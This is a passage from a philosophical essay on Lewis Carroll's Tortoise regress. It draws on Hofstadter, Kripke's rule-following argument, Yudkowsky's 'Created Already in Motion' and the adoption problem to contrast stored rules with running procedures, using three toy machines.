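Later in Chapter XX, Hofstadter describes a regress about evidence in disputes between scientists and believers in the paranormal. The two sides disagree about what the evidence shows and about what counts as good evidence. Settling the second question would take evidence about evidence, and they could disagree about that too. Both sides' brains reach conclusions without being told how, yet the conclusions are incompatible. The hardware ensures that each side stops somewhere in the regress, but it does not determine which side has stopped in the right place.

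Philosophers have a precise version of this problem. Fumerton (2015), in *What the Internalist Should Say to the Tortoise*, defends the view that someone who believes P on the basis of evidence E must have justification for believing both E and that E makes P probable. For example, someone who expects rain because of dark clouds must have justification for thinking that dark clouds make rain likely. Critics object that Fumerton failed to learn the lesson of Carroll's dialogue.

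Whether they are right depends on where the second belief gets its justification. If it always rests on more evidence, the person needs another belief about what that evidence makes probable, and the series never ends. It can end if people can sometimes recognise that evidence makes a conclusion probable without inferring this from anything else. The regress would then stop at something the reasoner understands, whereas Hofstadter's stops at what the hardware does.

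### Which rule does the hardware follow?

Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which is that the behaviour of a brain or a machine may not determine which rule it is following.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the problem with addition. Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks me for 68 + 57. I answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" I have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so I should have answered 5. All my past answers fit both rules. If I reply that I learned a general instruction for adding, the sceptic can interpret the words of that instruction in a nonstandard way too.

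Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that appealing to a rule built into a machine does not help, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs the argument. A real machine has limited memory, so it cannot multiply every pair of numbers. It also makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down. Its behaviour therefore fits multiplication and "nultiplication" equally well. Nultiplication gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero for larger ones.

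A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. The same output can be an error under one program and correct under another, so nobody can identify the malfunctions without first knowing which program the machine is supposed to run. The claim that the machine would always give the product if it did not malfunction therefore assumes that it is supposed to multiply.

It is also unclear which rule a machine follows when it performs detachment. The machine would run out of memory long before it reached the thousand-and-first hypothetical in Carroll's story, so its behaviour would fit both detachment and a rule that allows detachment only for shorter strings. Even an AND gate is ambiguous, because the same gate computes "or" if engineers decide that a low voltage means "true" and a high voltage means "false".

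In practice, engineers know what a gate is for because someone designed it. Samuel relied on this when he wrote that a machine puts out only what someone has put in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". An output counts as a malfunction, rather than a surprising success, only because it departs from the designer's plan.

But as Burgess points out, a brain has no human designer whose plan could settle which rule it is following. It is therefore easier to say which rule a machine is following than which rule a brain is following, the reverse of the devil's advocate's view that rules are a special problem for machines. People cannot use a designer's plan to explain their own minds, though, because the plan is itself a state of the designer's brain.

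Kripke's argument threatens Hofstadter's claim that rules of reasoning are embedded in the hardware, since the physical facts seem to fit several different rules. It does not revive the regress of application, because the gate's output still rises, and the brain still reaches a conclusion, whatever rule we say they are following.

One defense of that claim is that a person means addition if they reliably give the sum in normal conditions, when they are sober and alert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus could also reliably give the sum, and be wrong whenever the numbers were large. To exclude this, the definition of normal conditions would have to include that the person means addition, which is what the defense was supposed to explain.

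David Lewis gave a more promising answer, which is that someone who adds large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while someone who quadds them is not, because quaddition has an extra clause that corresponds to nothing in their past. The answer also works well for detachment, because the same circuitry handles short and long strings until the memory runs out. However, Lewis needed an objective standard for which properties are more natural than others, and Boghossian doubts that one standard could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw has since argued that ordinary ideas of regularity and uniformity are enough. On either view, the hardware embodies detachment only because detachment is the best description of what it does.

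John McDowell and Barry Stroud instead reject the sceptic's assumption that whatever people have in mind when they use a word must be interpreted before it can guide them, with each interpretation then needing another. McDowell replies that understanding does not always involve interpretation. Hofstadter's reply to the message regress is similar, since he holds that a reader's brain responds to some marks without first decoding an explanation of them. But Hofstadter explains that response by physics, while Stroud denies that anyone can explain meaning in terms that do not already involve it. The brain of a reader who takes a Japanese message for Chinese also follows the laws of physics, so Hofstadter still needs some way to count that response as a mistake.

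## Data, procedures and interpreters

A computer has a memory, which holds patterns of bits, and a processor, which changes them. On the computational reading of Carroll's regress, Achilles keeps adding to the memory but lacks a processor. The Tortoise turns every rule he offers into stored data, which do nothing until a procedure acts on them. A procedure here is an operation that a machine carries out, and a description of that operation is only more data.

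Hofstadter comes close to this reading without stating it. He says that the Tortoise flattens rules into strings, but most of what he says about programs and data concerns other problems. In the nearest passage, in Chapter XX, he is explaining how programs can modify themselves rather than discussing Carroll. His example is LISP, a programming language whose programs have the same form as the lists they work on, so a LISP program can rewrite parts of itself. But it runs only because of an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out. Hofstadter points out that, at the interpreter's level, the interpreter is the only program running. The LISP program is data, and its changes to itself do not change the interpreter.

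### Interpreters and two kinds of knowledge

Hofstadter introduces interpreters in Chapter X, on computer systems. A processor can carry out only simple instructions in its own machine language, so a program in any other language must be compiled or interpreted. A compiler translates the whole program into machine language before it runs. An interpreter reads one line, carries it out, and goes on to the next, much as a simultaneous interpreter translates a speech without waiting for the full text.

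In the same chapter he explains that one stretch of memory can serve as a number, text or an instruction, depending on how the running program uses it. A rule can therefore be stored in memory beside the strings it applies to, and its bits alone don't identify it as a rule.

Chapter XI applies a similar distinction to people. Declarative knowledge is stored explicitly, like an entry in an almanac, so that a program or person can look it up. Procedural knowledge exists only in the way a program or person does something. In Hofstadter's example, you try to recall a number when asked how many people live in Chicago, but you picture your living room and count when asked how many chairs are in it. You also know which method to use, usually without noticing that you have chosen one.

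The two kinds of knowledge can conflict. Hofstadter observes that native speakers often don't follow the grammatical rules they learned in school and teach to foreigners. The Tortoise is a more extreme case. It can repeat everything Achilles tells it about what follows from what, but it never draws the conclusion. Most people, by contrast, use detachment all day but could not state it.

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, described in Chapter XVIII, shows how far knowledge can take the form of procedures. SHRDLU answered questions and followed orders about simulated toy blocks. It represented the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" as a search: find a block, check that it is red and that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports it. It could also turn some of what users told it into new procedures. If a user claimed to own the blocks that were not red, SHRDLU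 could use this to answer later questions about ownership. It could do this because Winograd had already given it procedures for turning English sentences into other procedures.

### Created already in motion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, stated the computational reading outright in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He quotes Hofstadter's version of the regress in symbols and the remark about flattening, then says that the Tortoise's mind needs a "dynamic" that adds Y to its pool of beliefs when the pool already contains X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so giving it more statements cannot get it to Y. His title refers to his conclusion that a mind has to start out already doing something, because no argument can set it going.

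Yudkowsky makes the same point about action. Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", an invented word for something like "right". The belief leads to no action unless the mind also sends plans it believes are fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. Adding the belief that sending fuzzle plans to that system is itself fuzzle does not help.

A commenter named Ari replied that the Tortoise could ask for another dynamic. Dynamic 2 would run Dynamic 1 in the right circumstances, Dynamic 3 would run Dynamic 2, and the regress would start again. Ari was told that dynamics "don't say things; they do things".

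That answer is right about the regress. If Dynamic 1 is already running, it does not need Dynamic 2. If it is not running, Ari has only a description of it, and a description of Dynamic 2 will not start Dynamic 1. Real computers have something like Dynamic 2, since an operating system decides which program runs next, but the operating system does not need another one above it.

Yudkowsky added a note to the post explaining that a dynamic cannot be written on paper, and that to make his text dynamic he would have to write a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page. But the applet's code would also do nothing until a computer ran it.

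His condition is also too strong as a description of people. One commenter knew the word "aqueduct" and knew that *aqua* is Latin for water, but had failed to connect the two. The commenter suggests that people often miss inferences because they never think of the relevant facts at the same time. People may also hold X and "if X then Y", find Y incredible, and give up X. To get past the Tortoise, a mind only needs a process that sometimes adds Y to its beliefs.

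### Three machines

Three simple machines make the reading easier to test. Each starts with the strings (A∧B) and ((A∧B)⊃Z) in its memory.

The *recorder* stores whatever anyone enters and does nothing else. Achilles can enter one hypothetical after another, as he did in the notebook, but none of them will be Z. He could enter Z, but then the machine would not have derived it.

The *detacher* has circuits that search its memory for a string x and a string (x⊃y), and then add y. Given (A∧B) and ((A∧B)⊃Z), it adds Z in one step, because the first half of the second string matches (A∧B) symbol for symbol. It holds no statement of the rule it applies. If its memory held A and B as separate strings instead of (A∧B), it could not add Z, because it has no built-in rule for joining them.

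The *rule-reader* has no circuits for detachment. Its memory has a separate area for rules, which contains one entry: "Find x and (x⊃y). Add y." It also has an interpreter, which works like this:

1. It reads the entry and tries (A∧B) as x.
2. It puts (A∧B) in place of x in the second pattern, which gives ((A∧B)⊃y).
3. It finds ((A∧B)⊃Z), which fits the pattern if y is Z.
4. It adds Z.

| Machine | Where detachment is | What runs | Result |
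|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Nowhere, or in a string | Storage only | Never derives Z |
| Detacher | In the circuits | Detachment | Derives Z in one step |
| Rule-reader | In the rule area, as text | An interpreter | Derives Z by following the text |

Achilles can change the rule-reader's logic by editing its memory. If he replaces the entry with Haack's invalid "modus morons", which infers x from (x⊃y) and y, the machine will not reach Z, because it would need Z as a premise. If he erases the entry, the interpreter keeps running but has no rule to carry out. If he removes the interpreter, he is left with a recorder that stores one more piece of text.

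The rule-reader shows that detachment can be data, so the Tortoise is not wrong to write rules down. The rule-reader's interpreter can be data too, if another interpreter runs it. A machine can be built to store any given rule as data, but one that stored all its rules only as data would do nothing, because nothing would carry them out.

3-Lisp, a version of LISP that the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith designed in the early 1980s, seems to break this limit. Every program in it has an interpreter, which has its own interpreter, and so on without end. A program can move up a level to inspect or change the interpreter running it. Smith could run the language on an ordinary computer because only finitely many levels ever do anything unusual. The rest all behave in the same standard way, so one fixed program can stand in for them, and the computer never has to work through the infinite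 series in the language's description.

Hofstadter's game Typogenetics, from Chapter XVI, works like the rule-reader. A player starts with a strand, a row of the letters A, C, G and T. Pairs of letters stand for operations such as cutting the strand or inserting a letter. The player translates the strand into a series of operations and applies them to a strand, which can produce new strands and therefore new operations. As in his self-modifying chess, each move can change the rules, but something stays fixed. In Typogenetics, it is the table that translates pairs into operations.

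### Who decides what counts as data?

The same statement can be used as a rule or as a premise. In Carroll's dialogue, A, "things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other", is a premise, but an engineer could instead build a machine that adds "x equals y" whenever its memory contains "x equals z" and "y equals z". Given that the two sides of the triangle both equal some third length, this machine would conclude that they equal each other. It would not need detachment, and its memory would not contain A.

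Smith's *Computational Reflections* (2026) presents a more general difficulty. Suppose we divide a computer's memory into two parts and call one the program and the other the data. Changing either part while keeping the other fixed will usually change what the computer does. Smith concludes that calling a change to the data "the same program on different data" and a change to the program "a different program on the same data" is an external interpretation, because nothing in the bit patterns supports the distinction.

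This applies to the rule-reader. We can call its rule a program and its strings data, or call both data for the interpreter. We could even treat (A∧B) as an instruction that makes the machine turn a conditional into Z. Smith's argument would refute the computational reading if that reading needed a natural division within memory between rules and premises.

But the computational reading needs only a difference between what a memory contains and what a machine does with it. Both of Smith's memory regions are inert if the processor stops, whatever we call them, and Smith himself holds that physical causes ultimately settle what a machine can do. His argument does rule out a careless version of the reading, on which the Tortoise's mistake is to put rules in the wrong part of the notebook, because every part of a notebook is inert.

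The difference between giving a system data and giving it a procedure can also be a matter of degree. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that a programmable mind can take on a new dynamic from a weak signal, while a rock must first be built into a machine. When Achilles types a new entry into the rule-reader, he changes what the machine does, so in one sense he has given it a procedure. This works only because the machine could already act on the entry.

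### Accepting a rule without following it

According to the computational reading, the Tortoise accepts each rule as true but does not act on it. Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, doubts that anyone can do this. He starts by changing what Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept. Instead of C, Achilles offers a hypothetical that mentions itself:

- C′: if A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true.

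The hypothetical leading from A, B and C′ to Z is C′ itself. If the Tortoise accepts all three, it has already accepted that hypothetical, and Achilles has nothing more to write down.

Simchen acknowledges that self-reference of this kind is dangerous. It can produce a form of Curry's paradox. Let C† be "if A and B and C† are true, then the moon is made of green cheese". Assume A, B and C†. The antecedent of C† is then true, so the moon is made of green cheese. This shows that if A, B and C† are true, the moon is made of green cheese, which is C† itself. We have therefore proved C† without assuming anything, so A and B are enough to prove that the moon is made of green cheese. Simchen avoids the paradox by using two hypotheticals, each of which mentions the other instead of itself.

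Either version stops the series of new hypotheticals, but neither produces Z. If Achilles enters C′ in the recorder, it will hold A, B and C′ but derive nothing. The recorder does not contradict itself, because it never denies C′. Simchen agrees that the Tortoise may still fail to draw the conclusion, but thinks this is a fact about the Tortoise's psychology and not a threat to rules.

Simchen then considers the reply that the Tortoise accepts C′ as a truth but not as a guide to action. This reply goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1946: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Simchen rejects the distinction. He argues that accepting that something licenses an inference already means treating the inference as licensed. On his view, a rule is a representation of behaviour, which people use to explain, predict or teach it. He thinks that looking for the rule inside the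 behaviour as well confuses the representation with what it represents.

This warning is fair for the detacher, whose circuits add y when x and (x⊃y) are present. "Detachment" is our description of what they do. But the rule-reader contains a representation of its rule, and editing that representation changes what the machine does. The same text has no effect if Achilles puts it among the ordinary strings, where the interpreter does not look for rules. So holding a rule as one more statement is clearly different from holding it as a guide.

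Simchen could answer that storing a sentence is not the same as accepting it. He allows that someone can mouth the words of a rule without acknowledging it. Perhaps the recorder does not accept anything, and neither does a Tortoise that never acts on what it claims to believe. In that case the Tortoise never accepts C, even though it agrees to when Achilles asks. The computational reading is compatible with this, and would then describe the Tortoise as having a record of the words instead of acceptance.

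### The adoption problem

If Kripke's adoption problem is real, Achilles cannot get the Tortoise to start using detachment just by telling it the rule. In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) trace the problem to a lesson Kripke drew from Carroll's dialogue. *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic* (Finn 2019) quotes a lecture in which Kripke says that if you tell yourself such rules, "they either don't help you or they were superfluous anyway".

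The recorder and the detacher illustrate the two halves of this dilemma. Adding a statement of the detachment rule gives the recorder another useless string, and the detacher does not need the statement.

Romina Padró's *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* defines adopting a logical principle as first accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, developing a practice of inferring in accordance with it. The causal link matters because people can acquire habits of inference in other ways. A child might learn to use "if" through practice and correction, without ever accepting a statement about how to use it.

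By this standard the rule-reader looks like a counterexample. It does nothing with (A∧B) and ((A∧B)⊃Z) until Achilles enters the rule, and that entry causes it to derive Z.

By Finn's argument, this is less of a counterexample than it seems. Every rule of inference is general, covering all cases of some kind, and conditional, specifying what to do if such a case arises. To use any rule, a reasoner must therefore apply a general statement to a particular case, which logicians call universal instantiation, and act on a conditional, which is called detachment. The rules for these two steps are themselves general and conditional, so nobody can follow a statement of them without already being able to do what they describe. The rule-reader's interpreter has both abilities. When it tries (A∧B) as x, it applies a general pattern to a particular string, and when it adds Z because the patterns match,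 it acts on a conditional instruction.

Still, before Achilles typed in the rule, the machine could not draw a conclusion from any string containing ⊃, and now it can. If acting on conditional instructions counts as using detachment, the machine used it all along, but if detachment means drawing conclusions from conditional statements, the machine learned it by being told. The second description seems to me a better account of what changed, but it does not help Achilles, since a Tortoise that also cannot carry out general instructions would learn nothing from him.

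Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, defends adoption by separating following a statement of a rule from using the rule. A learner is guided by the statement and becomes able to use the rule only at the end of the process. Nava designed this account to avoid a regress that Boghossian and Wright had raised against the idea that learners acquire a new rule by inference.

Hofstadter describes two ways of running a program, interpreting and compiling. The rule-reader follows its text line by line, as an interpreter does. If it also had a compiler, it could translate the text into machine instructions once and then work like the detacher, without consulting the text. But it would need the compiler first. Similarly, Nava's learners need six privileged rules, including universal instantiation and detachment, in order to adopt others.

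Hofstadter describes a similar starting point in Chapter X. Once programmers had written a small compiler, they could use it to translate larger compilers written in the language it handled. He compares this to a child who knows enough of a language to use it to learn more. The programmers had to write the first compiler in some other language, and the child has to learn its first words without anyone explaining them.
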